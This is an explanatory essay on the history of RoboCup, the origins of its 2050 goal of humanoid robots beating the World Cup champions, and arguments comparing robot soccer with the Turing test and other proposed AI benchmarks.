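# RoboCup and the Robot World Cup Goal: What Physical Contests Do for AI Research

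## What is RoboCup, and where did its 2050 goal come from?

RoboCup, short for Robot World Cup Initiative, is a yearly robotics competition and research meeting, best known for soccer matches between teams of robots. No person steers the robots during a match. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics began planning RoboCup in 1993 and held the first tournament in Nagoya, Japan, in 1997. AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) describes the goal of the RoboCup Federation, which runs the competition, as having humanoid robots beat the most recent World Cup winners by 2050, playing without human control. The founders also claimed that pursuing such a goal advances AI research.

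A RoboCup event lasts about a week. Teams, mostly from universities, set up their robots and make trial runs, then play group matches and knockout rounds, while researchers present papers at a workshop. The fourth event, in Melbourne in 2000, drew 83 teams, about 500 participants and some 5,000 spectators, according to *RoboCup-2000* (Stone, Asada and colleagues, 2000). One semi-final, between Cornell University and Ngee Ann Polytechnic of Singapore, was goalless after extra time, and Cornell won 4–3 on penalties. Some leagues also set technical challenges outside the matches. In Melbourne, the four-legged robot league's organisers placed one robot and a ball at random on the pitch and gave the robot three minutes to score. They chose the positions only after every team had handed in its software, so nobody could tune a program to them. Six teams scored, in 90 seconds on average.

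A league is a competition class with its own robots and rules. The main ones over the years have been:

- Simulation: programs play on a virtual pitch, with a separate program for each player.
- Small-size: wheeled robots, at most 18 cm long in the early rules, chase an orange golf ball while a camera above the pitch tracks the play.
- Middle-size: larger wheeled robots carry their own cameras.
- Standard Platform League: every team uses the same robot, so the teams compete on software alone.
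- Humanoid League: robots with two legs, two arms and a head play on foot. In 2026 the Federation merged it with the Standard Platform League to form the Humanoid Soccer League.
- Rescue, home and industrial leagues: robots search disaster sites, do household jobs or handle factory tasks.
- RoboCupJunior: schoolchildren enter robots in soccer, rescue and dance.

AI researchers would call most of these leagues benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared task with a fixed way of scoring, used to compare systems and track progress. In the Turing test, the most famous test of machine intelligence, a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation with a judge. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and a program can take it without a body. A physically grounded benchmark, by contrast, is one that a machine can pass only by sensing and acting in the physical world. Matches between real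 robots fit that definition, but those in RoboCup's simulation league don't, even though the simulated players face many of the same tactical problems.

### Mackworth's soccer players

Robot soccer began as an example in an argument about what was wrong with AI. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), was dissatisfied with a style of research he labelled "Good Old Fashioned Artificial Intelligence and Robotics". A robot in that style has three separate parts. One turns camera images into symbols, another reasons about the symbols to produce a plan, and the last carries out the plan. *On Seeing Robots* (Mackworth, 1993) lists eight assumptions, usually unstated, that researchers had to make for such a robot to work.

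Four of them concern the robot's knowledge: everything useful can be described in terms of individual things and the relations between them; the robot's beliefs are true and justified; its knowledge is definite; and its knowledge is complete, so it can treat anything it cannot infer as false. The other four concern the world: only the robot changes it; there is only one agent; a full description of the world lets the robot predict every effect of an action; and actions are discrete and happen one after another.

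Together these give the robot the powers of what Mackworth called an omniscient fortune teller. It needs to look at the world only once, at the start, and can then plan a complete sequence of actions and carry it out. Mackworth compared this to dead reckoning, in which a navigator calculates a ship's position from its speed and heading without checking it against landmarks, so small errors accumulate.

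Mackworth then asked the reader to imagine a robot that plays soccer. It shares the pitch with teammates, opponents and a referee. Nobody can predict exactly where a kicked ball will go, even knowing all the relevant factors. Players run while the ball is in the air, so events overlap. Mackworth said soccer violates all eight assumptions, which slightly overstates the case. Seven of them do fail in soccer, but he gave no example against the one about individuals and relations, and a program can describe a match quite well in terms of players, a ball and the distances between them.

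In *Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution*, Mackworth (2009) recalled that his group had working robot players before he made the proposal. The first two were toy radio-controlled monster trucks named Zeno and Heraclitus. They were too big for the laboratory, so the group switched to model Porsches on a table. Soccer was a modest part of the 1993 paper. Mackworth gave as much attention to a vision system that lets a remotely operated excavator monitor its own arm, and he didn't mention a tournament or a match against people.

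A year later, in *Can Situated Robots Play Soccer?*, Sahota and Mackworth (1994) went further. They complained that AI had split into specialisms with their own conferences and journals, and proposed soccer as a common task to bring them back together. They argued for soccer partly because goals give an objective measure of success and researchers can average out luck by replaying a match many times. They tried this in a small tournament, in which their best control program played against cut-down versions of itself. The scores showed that a robot did better when it revised its aims as the situation on the table changed.

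The set-up gave the robots an easier task than human soccer players face. A colour camera above a table of 244 by 122 cm reported the position of each car and the ball 60 times a second, to within about a millimetre. Sahota and Mackworth admitted that this bypassed many problems of robot vision, and that their program played adequately only one against one. Progress after that was slow. In October 1996, less than a year before the Nagoya tournament, the cars kept getting in each other's way, and Mackworth said in UBC News' *UBC robots hold key to a safer future* (1996) that for the most part "they look a bit stupid right now".

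### From the Robot J-League to Nagoya

Meanwhile, a group in Japan had been looking for a large project. In its official history, RoboCup traces the plan to an October 1992 workshop in Tokyo on grand challenges in AI. Researchers there began to discuss soccer seriously, and studies followed on whether the technology, money and likely social effects justified a contest. In June 1993, a group that included Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided to go ahead and named the contest the Robot J-League, after Japan's new professional soccer league. Within a month, so many researchers abroad had asked to join that the group renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative.

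It is a little unclear how much the Japanese researchers owed to Mackworth. The official history credits him with the first mention of robot soccer but calls the Japanese work independent. Mackworth remembered that the Japanese researchers had started to think along similar lines and "saw our work and said, 'Looks good.'" Both accounts can be true, since they may have come across the Canadian robots after the Tokyo workshop. Mackworth's influence is clearer on Peter Stone, who was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and later wrote in Sony AI's *RoboCup and Its Role in the History and Future of AI* that Mackworth's paper had inspired him. Stone and his supervisor, Manuela Veloso, were among the first to join RoboCup.

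The organisers were going against the trend in AI research. Veloso told AIhub (2026) that in the mid-1990s many AI researchers had turned to the internet, working on search, language and software agents. Some of them could take part in RoboCup without a robot, because Itsuki Noda, at a Japanese government laboratory, wrote Soccer Server, a program that simulates a match on a flat virtual pitch, and distributed it over the web. At a large AI conference in Montreal in August 1995, the organisers announced that the first tournament would take place two years later, which gave teams time to build their players and find funding. A rehearsal in Osaka in November 1996 drew eight teams to the simulated contest, while the real robots only gave demonstrations.

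The first RoboCup proper took place in Nagoya in August 1997, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings. In *RoboCup-97*, Noda, Suzuki and colleagues (1998) reported ten teams with real robots, 29 in simulation, over 5,000 spectators and more than 150 researchers at the workshop. Other sources give different totals for the teams: "over 40" in the official history and 35 in Stone's report on the Melbourne event. On Noda's figures, about three quarters of the teams competed only in simulation, although supporters describe RoboCup as a physical contest from the start.

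The small robots played on a table-tennis table, chosen because researchers almost anywhere could buy one cheaply. Matches had two ten-minute halves and no offside rule. Carnegie Mellon won the small-size league, Humboldt University won the simulation league, and the University of Southern California and Osaka University shared the middle-size title. Attendance grew fast. In *Overview of RoboCup-98*, Asada, Veloso and colleagues (2000) put the crowd at the next event, held in Paris during the 1998 World Cup, at over 15,000. Mackworth estimated that the 2007 event in Atlanta had about 1,700 people and 1,000 robots.

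### What the founders argued

A few months before the Nagoya tournament, Kitano, Asada and colleagues (1997) published *RoboCup* in *AI Magazine*, presenting the contest as a "standard problem" for AI and robotics. In a version they revised after the tournament, they called the contest "a vehicle to revitalize AI research" and ended with the slogan "Let's get AI moving again!"

They argued that a long-term goal is a good way to promote engineering research. They called a project a grand challenge if reaching its goal would itself have a large social impact. A robot that plays soccer would not change society or the economy much, so they called RoboCup a landmark project instead. A landmark project is useful for what people must invent to reach its goal. The goal should require a series of technical breakthroughs, excite a wide public, and call for technologies that new industries can build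 on.

Kitano and colleagues modelled RoboCup on Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969. They granted that putting a few astronauts on the Moon had little direct economic value, but said that the technology and trained people behind the landing had become a foundation of American industry. Apollo also had intermediate steps, the Mercury and Gemini flights. RoboCup's first step was to build robots and programs that play "reasonably well with modified rules", and they were confident that even this would yield technology for a broad range of industries.

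The comparison with Apollo is weak evidence. RoboCup's founders cited President Kennedy's speech for their account of Apollo's goal, but they cited nothing for the industrial benefits. Apollo was also a single state programme with a huge budget, while RoboCup depends on separate teams that raise their own money and choose their own research questions. Even if the Moon landing helped industry as much as the founders said, a university contest might not.

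The second part of the argument is that AI needed a new standard problem to follow chess. A standard problem, in the founders' sense, is a common task on which researchers can evaluate rival theories, algorithms and designs. Chess had filled that role for decades, and Kitano and colleagues thought it had worked because a program's rating made progress easy to measure. But in May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess was nearly over as a challenge for AI. Kitano and colleagues proposed soccer next and drew up a table to show how it differs from chess.

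| | Chess | RoboCup |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Static | Dynamic |
| State change | Turn-taking | Real time |
| Access to information | Complete | Incomplete |
| Sensor readings | Symbolic | Non-symbolic |
| Control | Central | Distributed |

A soccer robot has to make decisions while the ball is rolling, usually from a partial view of the field, whereas a chess position stays the same while the player thinks and is fully visible to both players. A chess program is given the names of pieces and squares, but the robot must first find the ball in a camera image. Each soccer player is also supposed to act on its own judgement and still fit in with the team, while in chess one player controls all sixteen pieces on a side. These differences match much of Mackworth's list of assumptions. In 2009 he compared chess to a Sudoku puzzle with a second player added. He argued that it had lost its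 appeal as a way of pushing AI in new directions because it still has perfect information and moves whose effects are certain.

The table is a weaker argument for using real robots. Most of the right-hand column also describes Noda's simulator, where the ball kept moving while the programs computed and each program was supposed to control a single player. The early small-size league, which used real robots, fitted the column only loosely. Its overhead camera covered the whole pitch, and by 2000 a computer beside the field was tracking the players and sending them commands, so a team did not necessarily have incomplete information or distributed control.

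Asada, Stone and others on the RoboCup committee regarded the physical contest as the main one, though they also ran a simulation league. In *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge* (1997), they argued that traditional AI had neglected the body. A robot's sensing and acting depend on each other, because what it sees changes whenever it moves. Anyone writing a simulation also has to decide in advance which details matter, and may choose wrongly. The paper's example was wheel slip, which seems trivial but can dominate a whole team's behaviour. Real matches also give a learning program a natural range of experience, whereas simulations often rely on a statistical distribution assumed for convenience.

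Taken apart, the founders' case contains four claims, and each could turn out true or false without the others:

- Soccer forces researchers to combine vision, movement, planning and teamwork in complete machines. Kitano and colleagues named this as one of the major reasons why RoboCup attracted so many people.
- A common task allows researchers to compare methods. Here soccer starts at a disadvantage to chess, since a result depends on motors, batteries and lighting as well as on ideas, and the founders proposed nothing equivalent to the chess rating.
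- An exciting public goal draws people from different fields into joint work. The crowds in Nagoya and Paris support the part about excitement. They say little about the quality of the research.
- Work towards the goal produces technology that industry can use. This is the boldest of the four, and in 1997 it rested on the analogy with Apollo.

### How the goal acquired a date

The target has changed more than RoboCup's accounts suggest. In the revised 1997 paper, the ultimate goal was a robot team "which beats Brazil world cup team", Brazil being the reigning champions. Kitano and colleagues expected this to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries" and gave no year. They also offered a more modest goal, a team that plays like human players. They already saw humanoid robots as the eventual players, but a full team of them seemed impossible with the technology of the day.

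In the spring of 1998, Sony CSL's *RoboCup*, then the initiative's official web page, still mentioned neither 2050 nor a match with the world champions. It listed a humanoid league only as a possible future addition. The proceedings of the Paris event, *RoboCup-98*, described the opponent as "a human World Cup champion team" instead of naming Brazil, which lost the title to France that July. They also gave no deadline.

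The 2050 date probably comes from *RoboCup Humanoid Challenge* (1998), a paper with a subtitle adapted from Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon, which Kitano and Asada gave at a robotics conference in Victoria, Canada. Roboticists later credited the two men's humanoid challenge with the deadline. By November 2000, Stone and colleagues had written in their Melbourne report of humanoid robots that can beat the best human team "by the year 2050". In 2002 Kitano, by then president of the Federation, repeated the date to the press, as Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) records.

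Later accounts tend to date the 2050 goal to RoboCup's founding. *RoboCup*, a page by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, gives victory by 2050 as the original mission of 1997. Some of the founders say the same in Asada, Stone and colleagues' *RoboCup*. They may have discussed 2050 among themselves before anyone published it, but what they published in 1997 was vaguer and much more cautious.

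The current goal, stated in RoboCup's *Objective*, is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the winner of the most recent World Cup by the middle of the 21st century, under the official rules of FIFA, soccer's world governing body. Much of the surrounding text comes from the 1997 paper, with small changes. The goal is now said to take "decades of effort", with the mention of centuries dropped, and RoboCup's purpose is now to "promote" research rather than revitalise it. The distinction between a landmark and a grand challenge is also less clear, since the Federation calls RoboCup a landmark project and, a few lines later, calls its goal one of the grand challenges of the next 50 years.

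The Federation justifies the 50-year timeline by historical analogy. By its account, it took about that long to get from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo mission, and from the first digital computers to Deep Blue. Its *Media* page gives the same two examples in answer to the question of how anyone can reasonably project such a date. The interval is about right for chess, since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, dates from the mid-1940s and Deep Blue won in 1997. But the Wrights flew in 1903 and Apollo 11 landed in 1969, 66 years later, and the same interval from the first RoboCup would end in 2063. Both examples are also successes chosen in hindsight, and a list of technologies that people expected within 50 years and did not get would suggest the opposite conclusion. Neither kind of list shows how quickly robots' legs, batteries or vision will improve, so the date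 is best read as a round number that the founders found encouraging.

The 2050 deadline and the requirement to play by FIFA's rules made the goal stricter. Nobody can show that a plan for "decades, if not centuries" has failed, but anyone will be able to check whether a team of robots has beaten the World Cup champions by 2050. FIFA's rules matter as much as the date because they don't allow a table-tennis table as the pitch, a ball coloured to help the robots see it, or an overhead camera. The RoboCup Federation is approaching those rules in steps. Each league's technical committee reviews its rules every year, guided by a plan for the next five to ten years, and is supposed to bring them closer to the conditions of the real game.

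## Why might winning at soccer be a better goal for AI than passing as human in conversation?

RoboCup's founders compared soccer with chess, but AI already had an older and more famous goal in the Turing test. Reaching a goal can be good evidence that a machine is intelligent, and working towards it can lead researchers to build more capable machines. Most of the case for soccer rests on the second benefit, though conversation has a stronger claim as proof of intelligence.

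Turing based his test on a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer a judge's written questions, each trying to persuade the judge that they are the woman. He replaced the man with a machine. Most later versions leave out the players' sex, and the judge only has to tell a person from a machine. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

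Readers disagree about whether Turing wanted anyone to stage the imitation game. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford took it as a definite goal for a research programme. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), it is an illustration within a longer argument, since Turing described several variants of it. His paper partly supports both readings. He wrote that he was asking about "imaginable computers" rather than those of 1950, but he also outlined research on learning machines that might one day play the game well.

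### Chatbot contests

In the early 1990s Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, funded a contest between chatbots, programs that converse in text. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, his only two conditions were that the contest take place every year and that somebody win a prize each time. The first winner received $1,500, and Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full Turing test.

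The best entrant won money however bad it was, so programmers had good reason to work on appearances. One winning program sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. Hayes and Ford concluded that success in the game calls for "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence.

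The most publicised result came in June 2014 at the Royal Society in London. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which its programmers presented as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, held five-minute conversations with 30 judges and persuaded a third of them that it was human. The boy's age and nationality served as an excuse for his clumsy English and the gaps in his knowledge. Kevin Warwick, one of the organisers, treated a prediction of Turing's as a pass mark of 30 per cent and announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014) interprets the test more strictly, so that a program passes only if judges do no better than chance at telling it from a human in an open-ended conversation.

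Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, defended the result but claimed very little for it. They counted an "unsure" verdict from a judge as a point for the machine, and pointed out that a program could therefore pass by saying nothing. When a technical fault silenced the chatbot Cleverbot throughout one conversation at the Royal Society, the judge was unsure. They accepted that even a switched-off computer might pass, and concluded that the test measures a machine's ability to communicate and has nothing to do with human-level intelligence. If they are right, researchers have little reason to make the five-minute version their goal.

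### Cohen's complaints

In a talk at a national AI conference in 2004, published the next year, the American computer scientist Paul Cohen asked what kind of challenge leads researchers to build more capable machines. He set aside the question of whether machines can think. Like the question of whether there is life elsewhere in the universe, it interested him but made no difference to his work. He had three complaints about the Turing test as a challenge.

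One objection to the Turing test was that it combines many abilities into a single yes-or-no verdict. Hayes and Ford had explained why it can't give partial credit. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference between it and a person. Psychology students learn early on never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because nobody can tell afterwards whether there was no difference or the judge asked the wrong questions. The test also can't measure how close a player came. In the version where a man tries to pass as a woman, a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose, just like a man who hadn't tried.

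Cohen also thought the test was too hard to attempt, and he wanted a challenge that was only slightly out of reach. A test that no machine can pass gives no information, and few AI researchers were trying to pass this one. This complaint is much weaker now, because language models have improved so much that the test may count as passed, according to *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025).

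Finally, failing the Turing test does not tell programmers what to fix. Cohen compared it to failing a job interview, after which the candidate gets the same uninformative letter as nearly everyone else and doesn't know what to change. The philosopher Blay Whitby had made much the same objection in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), and thought that the test had distracted AI researchers from more promising work between 1966 and 1973.

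Cohen overstated this point a little. When he tried one of the Loebner entrants, he told it that his daughter's name was Allegra and asked what his daughter's name was. It replied by asking whether she was a big part of his problem. The transcript shows quite precisely what was wrong: the program could not remember a fact for the length of one message. It doesn't show how to build a program that can, but a recording of a robot falling over doesn't show how to fix the robot either.

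Hayes and Ford, and also Whitby, went further than Cohen and argued that imitation is the wrong aim. Their main example was flight. Early inventors gave their machines feathers and flapping wings because birds were the only things known to fly well. Engineers made progress when they stopped imitating birds and looked for general principles of lift and stability. Hayes and Ford remarked that no aircraft could pass a Turing test for flight, and that nobody minds. Whitby wrote that AI needed "intellectual tools" but risked building statues instead.

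This objection also partly applies to RoboCup. The 2050 goal requires robots in human shape, even though wheels are an easier way to get around a flat field. But soccer robots don't have to pass for people. A team could win with a completely inhuman style of play, whereas a chatbot that revealed how fast it can multiply would no longer pass as human.

### Scoring the two challenges

Cohen's remedy was a list of features that a good challenge should have, which he offered as conjectures to be tested by experience. He drew several of them from the success of robot soccer, so soccer predictably does well. The two challenges compare as follows on six of these features.

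| Cohen's criterion | Turing test | Robot soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated difficulty | Poor: a program passes or fails | Good: organisers tighten the rules each year |
| Simple success criterion | Fair: people dispute the pass mark, the time limit and the choice of judges | Good: score more goals |
| Diagnostic feedback | Poor, though transcripts help | Poor, though recordings of matches help |
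| Low cost of entry | Good: a computer is enough | Good in simulation, worse with real robots |
| Shared technology | Depends on the organisers | Depends on the organisers |
| Breadth before excellence | Good: a judge can raise any subject | Doubtful |

Soccer's clearest advantage is that RoboCup's organisers make the task harder a little at a time. When Cohen was writing, they had just decided to stop using special lighting over the pitches. Organisers of a Turing test could also make their test harder in steps, for instance by lengthening the conversation from five minutes to an hour. But Goostman got through five minutes by dodging questions, and better dodging would probably not get a program through an hour.

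The criterion for success in soccer is so simple that, as Cohen said, any child knows it. He also wanted scoring to be objective, automatic and frequent. He noted that machine translation researchers had become much more productive once a program could score their systems, sometimes every day. Soccer goals are objective enough, but RoboCup's main event is held only once a year, and Cohen wanted a challenge to run every few weeks or months.

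On cost, Cohen praised RoboCup because teams without robots could enter the simulation league, and because it was open to schoolchildren, who entered 200 junior teams at the event in Lisbon. Building a chatbot costs even less. He also wanted every participant to share their technology, so that a newcomer could begin with "last year's model" and have a chance of doing well. Neither soccer nor the conversation test requires this by itself, and a team that wants to win has a reason to keep its best ideas private unless the organisers forbid it.

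The score of a soccer match gives a team poor feedback. A team that loses 3–0 can't tell from the score whether its robots saw the ball too late, walked too slowly or stood in the wrong places, and the opponents may just have been very good. Cohen's comparison of a failed Turing test to a rejection letter fits this result about as well. The team has to learn what went wrong from recordings and the data its robots stored during the match.

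Soccer's breadth as a challenge is harder to judge. Cohen thought a challenge should demand breadth first and accept poor performance. He dismissed a program that plays chess brilliantly as "History!" but considered one that plays any two-person strategy game, however badly, a good start. Yet he listed beating the world champions at soccer as an example of a broad task because it takes a wide range of abilities. Soccer does require vision, balance, planning and teamwork, among other abilities, but they all serve one game. By the standard Cohen applied to chess, a good start would be a robot that plays any ball game, even poorly.

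Other critics of the Turing test had similar aims but did not choose soccer. In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) asked for objective scoring, as much automation as possible and a way to measure gradual progress. They proposed a series of events, modelled on the Olympic decathlon, that would test several kinds of intelligence and show where a machine was weak.

### Whole robots first

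Cohen's most original argument for soccer concerns the order in which researchers work. Engineers usually divide a problem, perfect each part and then put the parts together. Cohen granted that this had succeeded in many sciences but thought it a poor strategy for AI. He preferred a "developmental" strategy, named for the way children grow up. A small child is already a complete person who does many things badly and gets better at all of them together.

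RoboCup's robots have played complete matches since the first tournament, initially very badly, and have improved over the years. Cohen wrote that under the usual approach, the early competitions would have tested vision, navigation, communication and control separately, and people would probably still be waiting to see a whole team play a whole game. Playing complete matches also exposes faults that appear only when the parts work together, such as wheel slip, which worried RoboCup's founders.

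However, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, and the example of flight supports dividing a problem into parts. Hayes and Ford admired the Wright brothers for separating the problems of power, lift and stability and solving them one at a time. RoboCup's organisers also partly divided their problem, by allowing the small robots an overhead camera and by running a simulation league. It is fairer to say that they kept the game whole and simplified the environment in which the robots played it.

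### The other three challenges

Cohen recommended four challenges, including soccer and two that involve only text. He named one of the text challenges Handy Andy, after a college student in the news who sold term papers to classmates. A program would have to write a five-page report on any subject. In a contest, programs and invited humans might each write three essays in about three hours, with web access. Cohen thought that early entries would be little more than scraps copied from websites, and that later ones would show understanding and some original writing.

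Murray Burke proposed the other textual challenge in 2002. A program would learn language by reading, use what it had learned to read harder texts, and continue indefinitely. Cohen knew that critics accused robot soccer of rewarding clever engineering, and he liked Burke's challenge because it tests scientific hypotheses. One hypothesis is that a program can learn from text itself what it needs to understand text. Cohen thought the experiment was worth doing because of the objection that words must get their meaning from contact with the physical world.

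The fourth challenge was to match the skills of an eight- or nine-year-old at school, such as following instructions, doing long division, explaining why plants need light and writing a persuasive letter. In Cohen's sample letter, his daughter asked Disney to stop killing the dragons in its films.

Cohen admired soccer for its series of steps, clear goal and good organisation, and he expected purely verbal challenges to work just as well if people designed them with the same care. His argument therefore doesn't support physical contests in general. Language models can now write a five-page report on almost anything, which suggests that he was right at least about what was achievable.

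### Would a win prove intelligence?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a good case for conversation as evidence of intelligence. He argued that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to perform indefinitely many other intelligent actions. A judge may ask for a joke, a chess move or advice about a quarrel, and programmers can't prepare an answer to everything. Dennett added that a machine that passed could be expected to do well at other things, though failing wouldn't show that a machine was bad at them.

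Goostman doesn't refute this, because Dennett meant a machine that passes "fair and square", under a judge who asks searching questions for as long as necessary. Cohen agreed that this breadth was the one thing everybody liked about the test. Soccer has no comparable breadth. If robots beat the World Cup champions, people would know that machines can see, run, balance and cooperate at great speed, but they would have no reason to conclude that the same robots could follow a recipe or comfort a child.

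Supporters of embodied tests reply that conversation leaves out too much. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled in *The Case For Embodied Intelligence* that Turing himself distinguished embodied from disembodied intelligence in 1948. Turing thought that building a robot that learned by exploring the world was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but he judged the project too slow and impractical.

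The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, ranked possible tests by how much of a person the machine has to match:

- t1: a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess. Harnad called machines at this level toys.
- T2: everything a person can do as a pen-pal, for a lifetime if need be. This is his version of the usual Turing test.
- T3: everything a person can do with words, senses and body.
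- T4: the inner workings of the brain as well.
- T5: every physical detail, down to the molecules.

Harnad thought T3 was the right target and that T4 and T5 demanded more than necessary. People do much besides exchange words, so a test of whether a machine can do what people do should cover more than conversation. He also argued that words must get their meaning from somewhere, and philosophers call the question of how they get it the symbol grounding problem. If a program only relates symbols to other symbols, human readers have to connect them with things, while a robot can connect the word "blue" with blue objects by looking at them. Harnad gave the example of a letter with a blue object enclosed. A human pen-pal could comment on the object's colour, but a computer without sensors could not.

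Harnad drew further support from the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined answering letters in Chinese, a language he did not know, by carrying out every step of a program that could pass the pen-pal test. He argued that because he could run the whole program without understanding the letters, a computer running it would not understand them either. Harnad considered this a strong argument against understanding in a pure program, but not in a robot. A person can carry out a program's rules by hand, but can't become the robot's cameras and motors in the same way.

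These arguments support using robots more than they support soccer. A team that beat the World Cup champions would still be a toy on Harnad's scale, because soccer is only a fragment of what people do. T3 is also a worse research goal than the pen-pal test Cohen complained about, because it includes that whole test and adds a body. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) offers easier targets with its "embodied Turing test", in which machines would match the skills of animals. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

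In NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth replied to the Goostman announcement in June 2014. He objected that the persona of a foreign teenager gamed the judges, and that Turing's figure for how many judges a machine might fool was a prediction, not a standard. More fundamentally, he described intelligent systems as ones that deal flexibly with a complex, changing and often social environment, and inferred that "true AI necessarily involves robotics". That conclusion depends heavily on his description of intelligence, and anyone who thinks that proving theorems can show intelligence will not accept it. Seth also wanted researchers to examine how a machine produces its behaviour, which a soccer score reveals no better than a chat transcript does.

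### Replacing the Turing test

Some researchers tried to combine the two kinds of test. Charles Ortiz, who led an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance, argued in 2016 for a physically embodied Turing test. In one version, a construction challenge, a machine has to build something from a bag of parts. The idea was to test language, perception, reasoning and action together (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016, *Beyond the Turing Test*). The journalist Jia You (2015) described a version in *Science* in which a machine and a person would each operate a robotic arm, for instance to play with a toy, and talk about what they were doing. A judge would then assess how human the machine's performance was.

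Ortiz's test is broader than soccer because it includes language, and evasive answers would help a chatbot less, since the judge can see whether the toy moves. But the arm doesn't have to run, and no opponent interferes with it. Like the Turing test, the test also relies on a judge's opinion, which invites disputes that soccer avoids by counting goals.

The proposal was part of a wider effort to replace the Turing test. Manuela Veloso, a former president of the RoboCup Federation, organised a workshop for this effort with Gary Marcus and Francesca Rossi in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Its purpose was to design a set of contests called the Turing Championships. Marcus told Vice about an "Ikea test", in which a machine would follow the instructions for flat-pack furniture, first in simulation and later with real objects. Rossi said the aim was to advance AI, and that "the point of the test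 is not really to pass the test". RoboCup's founders had said something similar about soccer.

Yet Marcus and the other organisers wrote that intelligence has many dimensions and that no single test could measure it. Soccer isn't among the proposals they introduced, most of which dealt with language, pictures or school examinations. Hiroaki Kitano, one of RoboCup's founders, proposed building AI that makes scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Two of the people who had done most for robot soccer evidently thought AI needed other goals too.

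### People at the controls

A group at the Free University of Berlin had combined soccer with Turing's idea much earlier. *The Robotic Soccer Turing Test* (Rojas, Behnke and colleagues, 2000) started from the concern that energy might hold robots back from the 2050 goal longer than vision, balance or teamwork. Each cell in a human muscle releases its own energy by breaking down a molecule called ATP, whereas a robot has to supply all its motors quickly enough from whatever source it carries. Rojas and colleagues expected technology to take decades to match muscle. Even a team of robots that saw and planned as well as people would need better bodies before it could play against them.

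Rojas and colleagues thought Turing had faced a similar difficulty. Machines of his day couldn't produce natural speech, so he had everyone type. The researchers suggested doing the same for soccer by giving both teams robot bodies. Computers would control one team and people the other. Each person would see only the view from their own robot's camera, on a screen or a head-mounted display. They would steer with a wheel and pedals and press a button to kick. The test would have no judge, and the machines would pass by winning.

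When both sides have equally fast and strong robots, a win is some evidence that the winning side sees and decides better. The rules could also become stricter from year to year. Organisers might forbid the autonomous robots to communicate by radio, then require each one to carry its own computer, and eventually require legs instead of wheels.

The Berlin group had already played some matches in its laboratory. One robot had a camera pointing up at a curved mirror, which showed the whole field but in a distorted picture that people found hard to read. Another had a front camera with a clearer picture, but the driver had to turn the robot to look for the ball. The best driver, an undergraduate named Mark Simon, beat one robot and lost some other matches. Rojas and colleagues reported that the games were very close because the machines found the ball faster but the people drove better.

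These matches did not yet meet the group's own condition, because the autonomous robots still used a camera above the field while the people saw only what their robots saw. That difference helps explain why the machines found the ball sooner. The group also gave no scores. Even with equal cameras, a person who has spent a lifetime using two eyes and two legs would have to play through a small picture and a steering wheel, and might lose because of the controls. The test is good for comparing machines with people who drive robots, but it can't show whether machines play soccer as well as people do.

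Later researchers kept the human operator and brought back the judge. Zhang and colleagues proposed a test in which a person interacts with a robot for one minute, without words, and then decides whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled. In *AI or Human?* (2025), the robot also talks, finds its way around and handles objects.

The roboticist Michael Zillich worked out a fuller version in *Revisiting Turing and his Test* (Müller and Ayesh, eds., 2012). A robot and a human operator with the same sensor data would carry out the same tasks, such as fetching an object, while a judge put cables, glass doors and stubborn people in the way. The robot would get one score for completing tasks and another for how often judges took it for the human-operated machine. The tasks would come in fixed stages of difficulty, whereas RoboCup makes its rules harder every year. Cohen had praised RoboCup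 for these changes, but Zillich thought that they, along with the influence of a team's size and funding on its results, made the contest unsuitable as a repeatable test of robots.

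## How does RoboCup measure progress?

Zillich complains that RoboCup keeps changing its rules. The organisers make the game harder every year to push teams towards the 2050 goal, but they also want to know whether the robots are improving, which is easiest to see when the rules stay the same.

### Tightening the rules

The early leagues gave robots aids that made soccer much easier, and the organisers have gradually removed them. *RoboCup 2004 Competitions and Symposium* (Lima, Custódio and colleagues, 2015) and *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) describe most of the changes below. KidSize is the Humanoid League's class for its smallest robots.

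| Year | League | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Middle-size | No walls around the pitch, only a white line |
| 2004 | Most leagues with real robots | No special lighting; larger pitches |
| 2004 | Four-legged | No beacons at the centre of the pitch |
| 2005 | Humanoid (KidSize) | Matches of two against two as the main contest |
| 2008 | Humanoid (KidSize) | Three players per team |
| 2010 | Humanoid | No extra lighting |
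| 2013 | Humanoid | Both goals the same colour; no landmark poles |
| 2014 | Humanoid (KidSize) | Four players per team; pitch of 6 × 9 m |
| 2015 | Humanoid | Artificial grass; a ball at least half white instead of orange |

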